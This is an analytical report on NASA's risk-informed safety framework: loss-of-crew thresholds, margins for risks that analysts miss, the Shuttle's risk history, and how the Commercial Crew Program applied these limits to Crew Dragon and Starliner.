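NASA considered escape pods for the real shuttle. After the Columbia accident, adding one to the existing shuttles was estimated to cost $1 billion to $5 billion and take 6 to 8.5 years. The agency dropped the idea when it decided to retire the fleet by 2010.

### The risk-informed safety case

The handbook puts the burden of proof on the system's "provider", which may be a company or another part of NASA. The provider must convince the "acquirer", the NASA organisation commissioning the system, that the system is adequately safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It does so with a risk-informed safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

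The argument is structured as a tree. The top claim, that the system is adequately safe, rests on the claims that the system meets the minimum and that it is ASARP. Each of these rests on narrower claims, which the provider keeps dividing until evidence can support them directly. For instance, to support a claim that an engine will not wear out during a mission, the provider might offer failure rates from tests. It would also offer evidence that the tests are trustworthy, such as the qualifications of the people who ran them.

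A team that sets out to prove a system safe may notice only the evidence in its favor. The "risk-informed" part of the safety case is meant to counter this. The provider must also show that it has looked for ways the system could fail, analyzed them and responded to them.

An independent team then reviews the case on the acquirer's behalf, looking for flaws instead of trying to confirm it. NASA suggests that the team grade the weaknesses in the evidence for each of the most basic claims from 1 to 5. A 1 means the experts are at least 95% confident in the claim, and a 5 means they are at most about 35% confident. The team finally rates the whole case as acceptable or unacceptable. The provider updates the case for each major review, since a budget cut or a design change may undermine an argument that was once sound.

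Dezfuli and colleagues divide the work of arguing that a system meets the minimum between its provider and the NASA program managing the provider. In the escape pod example, the provider would argue that its calculated risk of 1 in 625 is within the limit of 1 in 500. The program would have to show that this limit is strict enough to keep the total risk, including any risks the analysts missed, below 1 in 100. The part of NASA that set the threshold would then judge both arguments together.

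This division is sensible, because a contractor may know its own vehicle well but has little basis for judging how much past analysts tended to miss. The escape pod example blurs the division, because the provider argues that better management has reduced the risks its analysts are likely to miss, which would make its vehicle look safer. The provider benefits from that conclusion, and an evaluator would find it harder to check than the results of an engine test.

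A provider has to argue separately that its system is ASARP. NASA accepts that part of this argument will concern process, such as whether the provider prioritized safety in its design decisions. Later guidance from NASA (2025) continues the move away from accepting risks mainly because a system complies with prescribed requirements.

Even a strong safety case does not bind the manager who makes the final decision, which NASA wants to be informed but "not constrained" by the case and its evaluation. The handbook offers guidance on every element of the framework except accepting the risk.

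### Who decides what is reasonable?

One objection to ASARP is that managers can stretch "reasonably practicable" to fit whatever the program has already decided to do. Dezfuli and colleagues concede that the ASARP region has no sharp boundaries and that finding it takes "engineering and management judgment". The managers who exercise this judgment also have to meet budgets and launch dates. British operators face the same temptation, but an outside regulator and the courts can overrule them.

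The handbook's answer is to make the judgement explicit. Engineers should show the manager how much safety a change would add, what it would cost in other areas, and how close each measure is to its limit. The manager can also express preferences as a utility function, a formula that gives every combination of risk and cost a score. In NASA's illustration, P is the loss probability and C is the amount spent on reducing it, in millions of dollars:

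- Up to $20 million, the score is −(3 + 2 log₁₀ P) × (1 − C/40).
- Above $20 million, it is −(3 + 2 log₁₀ P) × (3 − C/8), which falls much faster as spending rises.

Leaving the system alone, with a risk of 1 in 50, scores 0.40. Spending $10 million to cut the risk to 1 in 100 scores 0.75. Spending $22 million to cut it to 1 in 1,000 also scores 0.75, so the manager should be indifferent between the two improvements.

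That result is strange for a principle that is supposed to give priority to safety. Over 20 flights, the $10 million option leaves about an 18% chance of at least one loss, and the $22 million option leaves about 2%. The more expensive option scores no better only because it exceeds a $20 million allowance by $2 million. The formula makes this preference visible, so an independent reviewer could challenge it, but it does not justify the preference. Another manager could write a different formula and reach a different answer. In 2026, Everett still described identifying an ASARP option as challenging in practice and proposed a method based on expected value.

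The minimum limits the damage a lenient judgement can do. If a manager dismissed the escape pod as impracticable, the shuttle would still fail its threshold by a factor of almost five. But once a vehicle meets the minimum, whether it gets any safer depends on how managers interpret "reasonable" and how hard reviewers push them.

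## 2011 to 2014: a margin for risks the analysis misses

The threshold covers risk from every source, but NASA can compare it only with a calculated risk, which leaves out whatever the analysts missed. If the analysts had found only half of the invented capsule's risk, its calculated risk would be 1 in 286 but its actual risk would be 1 in 143, far above a limit of 1 in 270.

The handbook's remedy is a safety performance margin, a share of the tolerated risk that NASA sets aside for unknown and underappreciated risks. Designers must keep the risks they can calculate within the rest. To judge how large the margin should be, NASA's safety office and its consultants looked at how wrong analysts had been in the past.

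### What analysts tend to miss

Probabilistic risk assessment is good at tracing how a part's failure spreads through the connections engineers designed. According to Dezfuli and colleagues, the scenarios it misses usually involve organisational problems, or parts of the vehicle affecting each other in ways nobody intended. In the 1986 Challenger accident, hot gas leaked past an O-ring seal in a booster rocket and ruptured the fuel tank beside it. In the 2003 Columbia accident, a piece of foam insulation from the fuel tank punctured the front edge of a wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry. Tests of separate subsystems rarely reveal such chains of events, and flying the complete vehicle often enough to find them costs too much.

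Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, class both dangers as underappreciated. In a longer version from 2016, Benjamin and colleagues explain that engineers already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the shuttle. They underestimated both risks, largely because earlier flights had succeeded and because nobody had properly validated the models. An analyst could therefore have listed both scenarios and still produced an estimate of total risk that was far too low.

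NASA already kept a margin on a spacecraft's mass, and it required projects to have enough spare money and time for 70% confidence that they would finish within budget and on schedule. These reserves are needed because estimates can be far too low. The shuttle program, for example, cost 4.6 times its 1970 estimate after adjusting for inflation. But NASA's policies required no similar reserve for risk. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that the same habits lead to underestimates of both cost and risk. Unlike an overspent budget, excess risk may stay hidden until there is an accident.

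### The shuttle in hindsight

The shuttle is the best test of the problem, because analysts estimated its risk repeatedly over almost three decades. NASA lists these results in the handbook:

| Year | Analysis | Estimated chance of losing the crew on one flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Co., from engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | R. K. Weatherwax of SERA Inc., making more use of data | About 1 in 35 |
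| 1995 | First in-house assessment, covering ascent, entry and landing but only some systems | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar unpublished analysis that did not integrate the vehicle's elements | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010 | Full assessments after the Columbia accident | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

Even the more cautious end of the 1982 range is almost 30 times more optimistic than the estimate from a year later.

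*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reexamined this history using the shuttle's latest risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights and both accidents. Hamlin's team changed the model to match the shuttle's design at a series of important flights, starting with the first, and recalculated the risk for each. The results estimate the risk of the shuttle as it was in 1981 or 1997, using what analysts knew in 2010.

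The estimated risk for the first flight was 1 in 12. collectSPACE's account of the study gives slightly different figures for the early flights, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. At the time, managers believed the risk was 1 in 100,000, and engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100.

The flight record gives a rough check on the hindsight figures. The shuttle flew 24 times before the Challenger accident without losing a crew. The chance of that is about 12% at a constant risk of 1 in 12, about 7% at the figures on collectSPACE, and about 50% at Weatherwax's 1 in 35. So if Hamlin is right, the early crews were somewhat lucky. The flight record alone fits 1 in 35 a little better. It fits the 1982 estimate poorly, since even at 1 in 1,000 the chance of a loss in the first 25 flights would have been only about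 2.5%.

After Challenger, the risk changed in jumps. The next table lists the changes NASA reports, and its last column applies them in turn to a starting risk of 1 in 10.

| Change to the shuttle | Effect on total risk | Resulting risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redesign after the Challenger accident | Down about 40% | 1 in 17 |
| New booster nose cap to protect against debris | Down about 53% | 1 in 35 |
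| New way of applying the tank's foam, without Freon | Up about 80% | 1 in 20 |
| Vent holes in the foam | Down by a factor of about 2.2 | 1 in 43 |
| Changes after the Columbia accident, including inspection in orbit | Down about 35% | 1 in 67 |

NASA changed the foam process to comply with a government directive against Freon, and did not expect more foam to break off and hit the shuttle. Around the same time, the calculated risk fell from 1 in 131 in 1995 to 1 in 234 in 1998, while the risk estimated in hindsight rose from about 1 in 35 to about 1 in 20. The 1995 figure understated the risk by a factor of almost four, and the 1998 figure by a factor of about 12. Both came from partial analyses, which explains some of the gap, but a manager who watched only the calculated number would have thought the shuttle was becoming safer.

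Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. Over the whole program it fell almost tenfold. A sequel, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), examines the times when the risk rose. One increase came from NASA's deliberate decision to disable the ejection seats that the earliest crews had, and another was an unintended effect of a main engine upgrade.

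To estimate how much of the total risk a good analysis would have missed, Benjamin and colleagues produced a second curve showing the risk a full assessment would have found if neither accident had happened. They took Hamlin's model and replaced the probabilities of two scenarios, a booster failure and a debris strike during ascent, with the much lower values that analysts assigned to those scenarios at the end of the program. This gives a known risk of 1 in 42 for the first flight, when the total risk was 1 in 12, about 3.5 times as high. The total was about five times the known risk before the 25th flight and about three times before the 87th.

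These ratios are uncertain. Nobody performed a full assessment in 1985, and analysts doing one might have given the O-rings a higher or lower probability than Benjamin and colleagues chose, although Weatherwax's 1983 estimate is close to the reconstructed 1 in 42. The "total" is also incomplete, because it leaves out any danger that analysts still hadn't recognised when the shuttle retired. Groen adds that Hamlin's curve reflects design changes but not growing knowledge, such as the reassurance engineers gain when a design works in flight.

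### Rockets and reactors

The shuttle lost only two crews, so Benjamin and colleagues also studied uncrewed rockets, which have failed much more often. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of 4,378 launches worldwide failed. They also compared early launches with the full record for 19 families of launcher. Among the first five launches of each family that flew at least five times, 21 of 75 failed, or 28%. Across all 3,665 launches by the 19 families, about 7% failed. New rockets were therefore about four times as likely to fail as the long-run average.

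They studied three launch vehicle families in detail. For each, they counted the launches it took to reach ten failures, divided ten by that number to get a failure rate, and then moved this ten-failure window forward through the record. Atlas, for example, had its first ten failures within 19 flights, an initial failure rate of 53%.

- **Soyuz and Molniya**, two closely related Soviet rockets, came out worst. Their total initial risk was about ten times their known risk. NASA attributes this to extreme time pressure early in the Cold War and a weak safety culture.
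- **Atlas**, an American rocket from the same period, had a ratio of about 3. NASA describes its developers as giving safety and schedule roughly equal weight.
- **Delta** had a ratio of only about 1. Its designers started from an existing rocket, Thor, which had failed on its first five flights, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Delta's own first flight failed and the next 22 succeeded.

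None of these early programs had a probabilistic risk assessment, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer "known risk" from the failure record. The term therefore means something different here than it does for the shuttle. For Soyuz and Molniya, the curve they fit to the total risk starts at 72%, and the curve for known risk starts at 7.3% and declines very slowly. The ratio of 10 comes from comparing these two fitted curves, so it is weak evidence of what Soviet engineers in 1957 would have predicted.

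For nuclear power, the accident record can be compared with a real prediction. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. By the end of 2012 the world had seen three such accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,000, which is four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, at ten times the predicted rate. However, the study was about American reactors, and only the Three Mile Island accident happened at one. With only three accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the overall ratio of actual to predicted rates is also wide, from about 0.8 to 12.

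Benjamin and colleagues infer similar ratios elsewhere, about 6 for some hydro-mechanical equipment and about 3 for US Army systems such as helicopters and missiles. A model of human error gives a fivefold increase when operators are always short of time.

### From past errors to a limit

The handbook turns this history into a safety performance factor, which is the total loss probability divided by the loss probability from known risks, before the first flight. The limit on the risk that analysts calculate is then:

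limit on known risk = safety threshold ÷ safety performance factor

NASA's escape pod example used a threshold of 0.01 and a factor of 5. Dividing the threshold by the factor limits known risk to 0.002, or 1 in 500, and leaves a margin of 0.008 for risks the analysis misses.

The margin should shrink over time. NASA assumes that after about 125 flights engineers will have discovered and fixed the important risks they had missed, so the known risk will equal the total risk. It also expects ordinary improvements to halve the known risk over those flights. The limit on known risk therefore falls along an exponential curve from 0.002 to 0.001, which becomes the safety goal. The limit is about 1 in 700 after 60 flights. The total risk should fall tenfold over the same period, from 0.01 to 0.001.

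To choose a factor, NASA offers the following guidelines. The evidence for every factor above 1 comes from a program's first 75 flights.

| Factor | Kind of system | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Has at least 125 cycles of operation behind it (or behind an equivalent system), and the risk has levelled off | All the programs after 125 flights |
| About 2 | New, but with familiar technology; mild time pressure at most; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management | Delta |
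| About 3 | New technology; at least moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least equal to safety; fairly hierarchical management | Atlas |
| About 3 | New technology and significant time pressure, but safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management | The shuttle, had it had its post-Columbia improvements |
| About 5 | New technology and significant time pressure; cost or schedule at least equal to safety; fairly hierarchical management | The shuttle as it was |
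| About 10 | Technology well beyond experience; extreme time pressure; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; highly hierarchical management | Soyuz and Molniya |

"New technology" here includes familiar technology combined in new ways or scaled up beyond what engineers understand, and designs so tightly coupled that a failure in one part spreads quickly to others. Benjamin and colleagues report that Guarro's *Quantitative Launch and Space Transport Vehicle Reliability and Safety Requirements* (2014) suggests factors of 10 or more.

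The factors apply only if the known risk comes from a thorough analysis whose results are consistent with those for comparable systems, such as the shuttle or the space station. A program can't leave out inconvenient scenarios to get a low figure and then rely on the factor to make up for them. The factor would not have been enough to correct the 1998 shuttle analysis, which put the risk at 1 in 234. Even multiplied by 5, that is only 1 in 47, while the risk in hindsight was about 1 in 20.

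The choice of factor matters a great deal. With a factor of 2, the invented capsule's total risk is 1 in 143, and with a factor of 5 it is 1 in 57. To meet a total limit of 1 in 270 with a factor of 5, its designers would have to bring the calculated risk down to 1 in 1,350. The 80% buffer in NASA's January 2011 levels for station flights amounts to a factor of only 1.8, which is lower than the handbook recommends for any new system. (What NASA did about this gap in practice belongs to the story of the commercial vehicles.)

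### A threshold for low Earth orbit

The handbook's illustrative threshold for a vehicle that carries crews to low Earth orbit also includes a factor of 2. Without a launch abort system, that threshold would be 1 in 25. Including an abort system lowers it by 80%, to 1 in 125. The 80% figure comes from a study by NASA's Ames Research Center, which calculated how often an abort system on the Ares I rocket would save the crew in accidents during ascent.

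Neither step is well supported. NASA describes the new vehicle's developers as working under moderate time pressure, with safety as the top priority, on a design with "significantly new technology". But NASA's table assigns a factor of 2 to systems without significantly new technology. The closest match is a factor of 3, which would give thresholds of 0.06 (1 in 17) without an abort system and 0.012 (1 in 83) with one.

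The abort calculation has a bigger problem, because an abort system can't help a crew in orbit or on its way home. NASA puts the share of the shuttle's known risk from those phases at 23%, but the three figures behind this add up to 0.0108, which is 45% of the shuttle's 0.024. Even if 23% is right, the crew would still die in all of those accidents and in a fifth of the rest. That leaves 38% of the original risk (0.23 + 0.77 × 0.2), whereas NASA calculates 24% and rounds it down to 20%. With 38%, the threshold becomes 0.015, or 1 in 65. If the share of risk from those phases is 45%, the threshold becomes 0.022, or 1 in 45.

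Correcting the factor as well would put the threshold between 1 in 43 and 1 in 30. A capsule may well be safer than the shuttle in orbit and during entry, which would justify a stricter threshold, but NASA's calculation is not based on that argument. On the handbook's own inputs, then, the level of risk shown to be achievable in the past is about three to four times its figure of 1 in 125.

### How much weight can the factors bear?

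Four space programs supply most of the evidence, and each factor above 1 rests mainly on one of them. Bad conditions also tended to occur together in these programs. The program under the most extreme time pressure, for example, also had the weakest safety culture. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of a rushed schedule from that of new technology or hierarchical management. The table has no row for a relaxed, well-run program that is trying something radically new.

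Benjamin and colleagues also knew how often each vehicle had failed when they described how its developers had worked, which could have made it easier to see a poor safety culture behind the vehicles that failed often. The second row for a factor of 3 is weaker still, since it describes a shuttle that never existed. In the June 2014 conference paper, Benjamin and colleagues justify the factor by the results the shuttle would have had if managers had put safety first. By November the handbook instead cited the results with the post-Columbia improvements in place, but kept the same factor.

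Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that different statistical choices would have given different factors. Other researchers, using other methods on the same launch data, got initial failure rates that were significantly higher or lower than theirs. The number of flights counted can also change the result. Delta failed once in its first five flights, a rate almost four times its long-run average of about 5%. It had no other failures in its first 23 flights, so its rate over that longer period was slightly better than the average.

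The ten-failure window doesn't solve this. Delta had only 14 failures in 271 launches, so its first and last windows share six failures, and comparing them can hardly reveal a trend. For Atlas, ten failures in 19 flights are compatible with a true failure rate from roughly 30% to 75%. Benjamin and colleagues defend the window because they mainly wanted to compare the rockets with each other, and because its results roughly agree with those from the first five launches of each. The window is reasonable for showing that Soyuz and Molniya started out much worse than Delta, but less reassuring when an engineer has to divide a threshold by one of the resulting numbers.

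NASA also based this margin on a best estimate of the missing risk, although its mass margins are meant to cover the upper end of what might go wrong. NASA argues that the missing risk is so uncertain that any high-confidence figure would be hard to justify, and that exceeding a risk limit is less clearly a reason to stop a project than being too heavy or running out of money. The first argument has some force. But a best estimate covers only the typical error, so it will often be too low, and the consequences are serious. If a vehicle just meets the limit of 1 in 500 and its true factor is 10 instead of 5, its total risk is 1 in 50, twice the threshold.

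Using a ratio also assumes that whatever reduces the known risk reduces the missed risks in proportion. NASA's example is inspecting the shuttle in orbit, which began because of foam but also revealed damage from tiny meteoroids. NASA concedes that a narrower fix would not have this benefit. Replacing one unreliable valve might lower the known risk from 0.004 to 0.002. With a factor of 5, the calculated total would then fall from 0.02 to 0.01, but most of that reduction would be in risks unrelated to the valve.

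Worse, a fixed factor can penalise a team for finding a risk that a less thorough team would miss. Suppose a vehicle just meets the 1 in 500 limit, and its analysts then discover a new accident scenario with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The vehicle is no more dangerous than before, but its known risk rises from 0.002 to 0.003 and its estimated total risk from 0.01 to 0.015, so it fails. The discovery should reduce the factor, since less undiscovered risk remains. But in the process that Dezfuli and colleagues describe, the program must either reduce the risk or persuade NASA that changes in the organisation or the program justify a smaller margin.

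The assumption that a system matures after 125 flights is most doubtful for crewed vehicles. Benjamin and colleagues fit the same exponential curve to all four programs, with total risk halving about every 40 flights. Hamlin studied only the shuttle and found that its risk fell in steps, with almost no progress for 25 flights and large improvements only after events such as the two accidents. The foam change also raised the risk after more than 80 flights. Design changes can restart the maturing process in other rockets too. *Reliability growth and the caveats of averaging* (2011) found that several failures of the Centaur upper stage resulted from design changes, and that the family's overall reliability growth curve was an average of separate curves for each configuration.

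Even on the smooth curve, the roughly nine flights to the station possible by the end of 2020 would have lowered a commercial vehicle's total risk by only about 15%, so almost the whole margin would still have been needed.

NASA anticipated much of this criticism. It writes that the example is meant to illustrate "a method and manner of thinking", that other ways of reading the data may be equally valid, and that disagreements between them are useful evidence of how uncertain the answer is. That is a fair defence of the table, but a weaker one of the low-Earth-orbit threshold, where some of the problems are arithmetic. It also doesn't tell a program manager what factor to use, and the manager needs one, because leaving the factor out is the same as choosing 1. The evidence from the shuttle, the early rockets and nuclear reactors makes a factor of 1 hard to defend for a new vehicle with new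 technology, but it is much less clear whether the right factor is 2, 5 or 10.

Two of the method's developers, Everett and Dezfuli, later proposed a more flexible version in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2018). It adds an entry for "unknown causes" to the risk model itself, for the whole vehicle and for its subsystems. Analysts start with a belief about the total risk based on experience with similar systems. For instance, launcher failure rates have historically fallen no lower than around 1 in 200, so a new launcher is unlikely to have a rate below 1 in 500. They then combine this belief with the calculated risk and an estimate of how much of the real risk such calculations usually include.

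In one example, the calculated failure probability averages 10% and the prior estimate of the total averages 30%, which leaves about 23% for unknown causes. The two parts add up to slightly more than the total because both kinds of failure can happen together. Each successful flight then lowers the estimate for unknown causes, whereas it barely changes an ordinary risk assessment. Someone still has to judge how complete the analysis is, but can enter that judgement as a range of values instead of a single factor.

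## 2011 to 2026: the threshold in the Commercial Crew Program

NASA first used loss-of-crew probability as a safety threshold in its Commercial Crew Program, which pays companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. In 2014, NASA signed fixed-price contracts worth up to $6.8 billion in total with Boeing for the Starliner capsule and SpaceX for Crew Dragon. In its 2018 report *NASA Commercial Crew Program*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how NASA was applying the threshold.

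According to GAO, the 1 in 150 threshold came from the 2011 memorandum, and breaching it would start a review of whether to terminate the program. The contracts used the stricter design requirement of 1 in 270, so a company could miss that requirement and still meet the agency's threshold.

### The limits for launch and landing

Ed Mango, then head of the program, described the requirements in a 2011 magazine interview quoted by Boing Boing. He said the limits for ascent and entry were each 1 in 500. They were separate because he did not want a company with a very safe ascent to skimp on protection during entry. The limit for the whole mission was 1 in 270. Mango attributed this figure mainly to debris and micrometeoroids, which could damage a docked capsule's heat shield at any time in 210 days without anyone noticing.

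A vehicle that only just met both phase limits would have a combined risk of 1 in 250 from ascent and entry, which breaks the mission limit even without the risk in orbit. The limits are compatible, because a company could do better than 1 in 500 in each phase, but the phase limits would matter only for a vehicle that was much riskier in one phase than in the other.

NASA's published requirements differ from Mango's account. The 2015 and 2017 editions of NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* set a single limit of 1 in 500 for ascent and entry combined. Analysts must calculate the risk of each phase separately, but only the sum has to meet the limit. A capsule with a 1 in 2,000 risk on ascent could therefore have a 1 in 667 risk on entry, the kind of trade Mango wanted to prevent. The newsletter 1517 quotes another version of the requirement, with a limit of 1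 in 1,000 for each phase, which adds up to 1 in 500. Business Insider was still reporting 1 in 500 for launch and 1 in 500 for landing when Crew Dragon first carried astronauts in 2020.

The published limit for the whole mission is also different, at 1 in 200. NASA revised the value in March 2015 to measure how well a design withstands debris and micrometeoroids. The calculation must exclude the station's protective measures, such as inspecting the capsule's heat shield, because NASA wanted to test what the company alone controlled. According to GAO, NASA made this change after signing the contracts, which still required 1 in 270.

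### Four tests for one vehicle

In January 2013 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2012* urged NASA to state its risk targets explicitly to all stakeholders. The panel was also concerned that commercial crew could have two safety standards if a company flew its own crew on a test flight under looser commercial rules. Five years later, GAO found that NASA officials planned to assess the same vehicles in four different ways.

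They disagreed about the limit and about what to include in the calculation. In 2014, NASA had updated its model of orbital debris to cover a wider range of orbits and debris sizes and account for the density of the material, which made any given limit harder to meet. A limit was easier to meet if the calculation counted inspections by the station's cameras.

The last column of the table shows how a hypothetical capsule would fare. Its combined risk from ascent and entry is 1 in 500. Its risk from debris is 1 in 600 under the older model and 1 in 200 under the updated one. Inspections would prevent half of the losses from debris.

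| Who judges | Limit | Debris model | Inspections counted? | Invented capsule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency certification review | 1 in 150 | Updated | Yes | 1 in 222, passes |
| Program office | 1 in 270 | Older | No | 1 in 273, passes |
| Contracting officer, if Boeing built it | 1 in 270 | Older | No | 1 in 273, passes |
| Contracting officer, if SpaceX built it | 1 in 270 | Updated | No | 1 in 143, fails |
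| Program's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | Updated | No | 1 in 143, fails |

GAO concluded that the risk NASA was accepting depended on who presented the result. It recommended that the officials agree on a method before certifying either vehicle. NASA partly agreed, replying that the program was accountable for meeting 1 in 270 and would request a waiver, a formal exception, for any vehicle that fell short. GAO pointed out that this did not settle which debris model to use or whether to count inspections.

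### Trouble meeting 1 in 270

Before the contracts, people at NASA hoped for much safer vehicles. Fox Business' *NASA's Latest Capsules Expected to Pose Greater Risks Transporting Astronauts* reports that after the Columbia accident the head of the astronaut office called for no more than one fatal accident in 1,000 flights. By the shuttle's retirement in 2011, the hope was for a risk of about 1 in 700, close to NASA's long-term goal of 1 in 750. Don Nelson, a retired NASA engineer, told Fox Business that the new vehicles could not achieve these figures "in the real world".

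Even 1 in 270 was difficult to meet. From 2015, one of the top risks the program listed was that neither company would meet it. *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* reports that in May 2017 Donald McErlean, a member of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, called this the program's "number one safety-related concern". He said the estimates depended heavily on an imperfect model of orbital debris, and he expected NASA would probably have to issue a waiver. If so, he wanted NASA to set out the alternatives and consequences formally and have the appropriate authorities sign.

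McErlean nevertheless thought the requirement was working. Both companies had put considerable time and effort into making their vehicles safer than they might otherwise have been. He also knew of no area where spending "even a small amount of money" would have made either vehicle considerably safer. That is close to the handbook's ASARP duty, but it was a panel member's judgement at a meeting, not a documented comparison of alternative designs.

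In November 2017 the program's deputy manager, Lisa Colloredo, said the companies' improvements included stronger heat protection and additional parachute tests, SpaceNews reported. She expected the companies to meet the requirement or come close enough that NASA would accept a variance. GAO reported that both companies also installed extra shielding against debris.

### The results for Crew Dragon and Starliner

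The waiver that McErlean had expected appears to have been unnecessary. In later updates, GAO reported that NASA had documented Boeing meeting the loss-of-crew requirement in its contract in August 2019 and SpaceX doing so in March 2020. NASA certified SpaceX's system that November.

For Demo-2, Crew Dragon's first flight with astronauts, NASA calculated a loss-of-crew probability of 1 in 276. International Business Times attributes the result to added safety features and procedures. NASA's calculation included one of those procedures, an inspection of the docked capsule for debris damage.

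News reports compared this figure of 1 in 276 with the contract's 1 in 270, but according to GAO's 2018 account, the contract did not allow credit for inspections. Crew Dragon's estimated risk was only about 2% below 1 in 270, so even a small credit could have decided whether it met the requirement. The figure therefore does not show that SpaceX met the contract, though NASA may have shown this with a separate calculation, since the contract concerned a 210-day mission and Demo-2 was a test flight.

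GAO's updates report that Starliner passed but give no figure. If the terms GAO described in 2018 still applied, Boeing passed using the older debris model, which is the easier test. According to a 2026 memo by NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman, the agency had also approved variances for Starliner from the outset, but the memo does not list the requirements they concerned.

### What became of the goal and the margin

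The 2015 and 2017 requirements describe their limits as consistent with NASA's "goals and thresholds", but they set only one limit for the whole mission. They do not mention 1 in 750 or set a date for reaching a stricter level. None of the four tests that GAO found uses the goal. The companies improved their vehicles, but the improvements that McErlean and Colloredo described were attempts to meet the contract limit before certification. The binding rules also called for upgrades after a vehicle entered service, until it reached its goal. Under a fixed-price contract, a company that has met its limit would normally have to pay for further improvements itself, unless NASA bought them separately, so it has little reason to pursue a goal that the contract does not require.

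The evidence for a margin is even weaker. Under the 2017 requirements, a vehicle passes if its calculated mean risk is no greater than the limit. NASA does not divide that limit by a safety performance factor to allow for risks the analysts missed. A separate plan guided the companies' methods, so an analyst could have included an allowance in the calculation. But NASA's certification test also compared a calculated risk with 1 in 150, the figure that was supposed to cover risk from every source.

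The gap between the contract limit and the threshold did leave room for a factor of 1.8. The next table applies larger factors, assuming that the calculation covers only known risks and, as before, that every flight has the same risk.

| Factor for missed risks | Total risk if the calculated risk is 1 in 270 | Chance of at least one loss in 20 missions | Calculated risk needed for a total of 1 in 150 |
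| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 270 | 7% | 1 in 150 |
| 2 | 1 in 135 | 14% | 1 in 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 90 | 20% | 1 in 450 |
| 5 | 1 in 54 | 31% | 1 in 750 |

With a factor of only 2, a vehicle that just met its contract would exceed NASA's risk threshold, and so would one with Crew Dragon's calculated risk of 1 in 276. With a factor of 5, the calculated risk would have to be 1 in 750 when the vehicle entered service, a level NASA had set as a long-term goal.

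A factor of 5 may be too pessimistic because it also multiplies the risk from debris, which analysts had studied closely and which affects any vehicle that stays in orbit for months. Suppose a vehicle's total risk is 1 in 270, with 1 in 500 coming from ascent and entry and the rest from debris. Multiplying only the ascent and entry risk by 5 gives a total of about 1 in 85, which is still much higher than 1 in 150.

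### Starliner's test flights

In December 2019, four months after NASA recorded that Starliner met its loss-of-crew requirement, the capsule flew its first orbital test, without a crew. A timer error disrupted the engine burn meant to put it into the right orbit, and the capsule used so much propellant that it could not reach the station. Engineers then found a second software fault, in the sequence for separating the service module before re-entry, and corrected it while the capsule was in orbit. According to NASASpaceflight (2024), that fault could have destroyed the vehicle if left uncorrected. AVweb's *Boeing ‘Almost Lost’ Starliner to Software Glitches* reports that Boeing budgeted $410 million to fix the problems and repeat the test.

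Isaacman writes in *Message from Jared Isaacman* that 13 of the 24 oxidizer valves stuck shut in August 2021, during preparations for the second test, and that three thrusters failed when the test flew in May 2022. He adds that investigators often stopped at the immediate cause of a problem, sometimes got even that wrong, and in other cases accepted the problem as unexplained.

Starliner launched with astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams in June 2024. As it approached the station, several thrusters failed, and for a time the capsule could not fully control its position and orientation. The crew and flight controllers recovered control and docked. NASA had planned a mission of 8 to 14 days but kept the capsule in orbit for 93 days and then brought it back without its crew. During the return, part of the crew module's propulsion also failed, leaving its thrusters with no backup for re-entry.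 Wilmore and Williams came home on a Crew Dragon in March 2025.

At first, NASA did not declare a mishap, and the Commercial Crew Program investigated itself. In February 2026, after an independent investigation, NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the same category as the Challenger and Columbia accidents (Bloomberg Government, *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters*, 2026). Isaacman cites the loss of control and costs a hundred times the minimum for a Type A mishap. He also writes that concern for the program's reputation had influenced the earlier decision not to declare a mishap.

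### What the loss-of-crew figure left out

Nobody was hurt on Starliner's 2024 flight, so it does not count as a loss of crew. It looks much worse under NASA's separate limit of 1 in 55 on the probability of losing the mission. A mission counts as lost if the capsule fails to dock, or if a fault leaves the crew dependent on the station because the capsule can't bring them home. Starliner failed to dock in 2019 and arguably had such a fault in 2024, which makes two failures in three orbital flights. If the true risk were 1 in 55, the chance of at least two failures in three flights would be about 1 in 1,000. The comparison is harsh because the limit applies to a finished vehicle and these were test flights, but it suggests that Starliner was far less reliable than NASA required.

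NASA's method of calculating loss-of-crew risk could partly hide such unreliability. If a fault made a capsule unfit to return, analysts could assume that the crew would wait at the station for a rescue mission. They could put the chance of a successful rescue at 97% to 99%, before counting the risk of the rescue capsule's own re-entry. If a capsule stranded its crew once in 20 flights and 98% of rescues succeeded, those faults would add only 1 in 1,000 to the probability of losing the crew on a flight. The assumption is reasonable, and another capsule did bring Starliner's astronauts home after its 2024 flight. But such a rescue helps only a crew that has reached the station, and Starliner lost control before it docked.

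The causes Isaacman lists are also hard to express as failure rates. Boeing's approach to the propulsion system allowed hardware to operate outside the limits it had been qualified for, so failure rates from testing might not have applied. NASA had supervised development too lightly to know the vehicle well enough to certify it with confidence. The agency wanted to keep two different crew vehicles, which had influenced its discussions of risk, and more than 30 scheduled launch attempts had built up schedule pressure. Some of these conditions resemble those for which the handbook suggests a factor of about 5.

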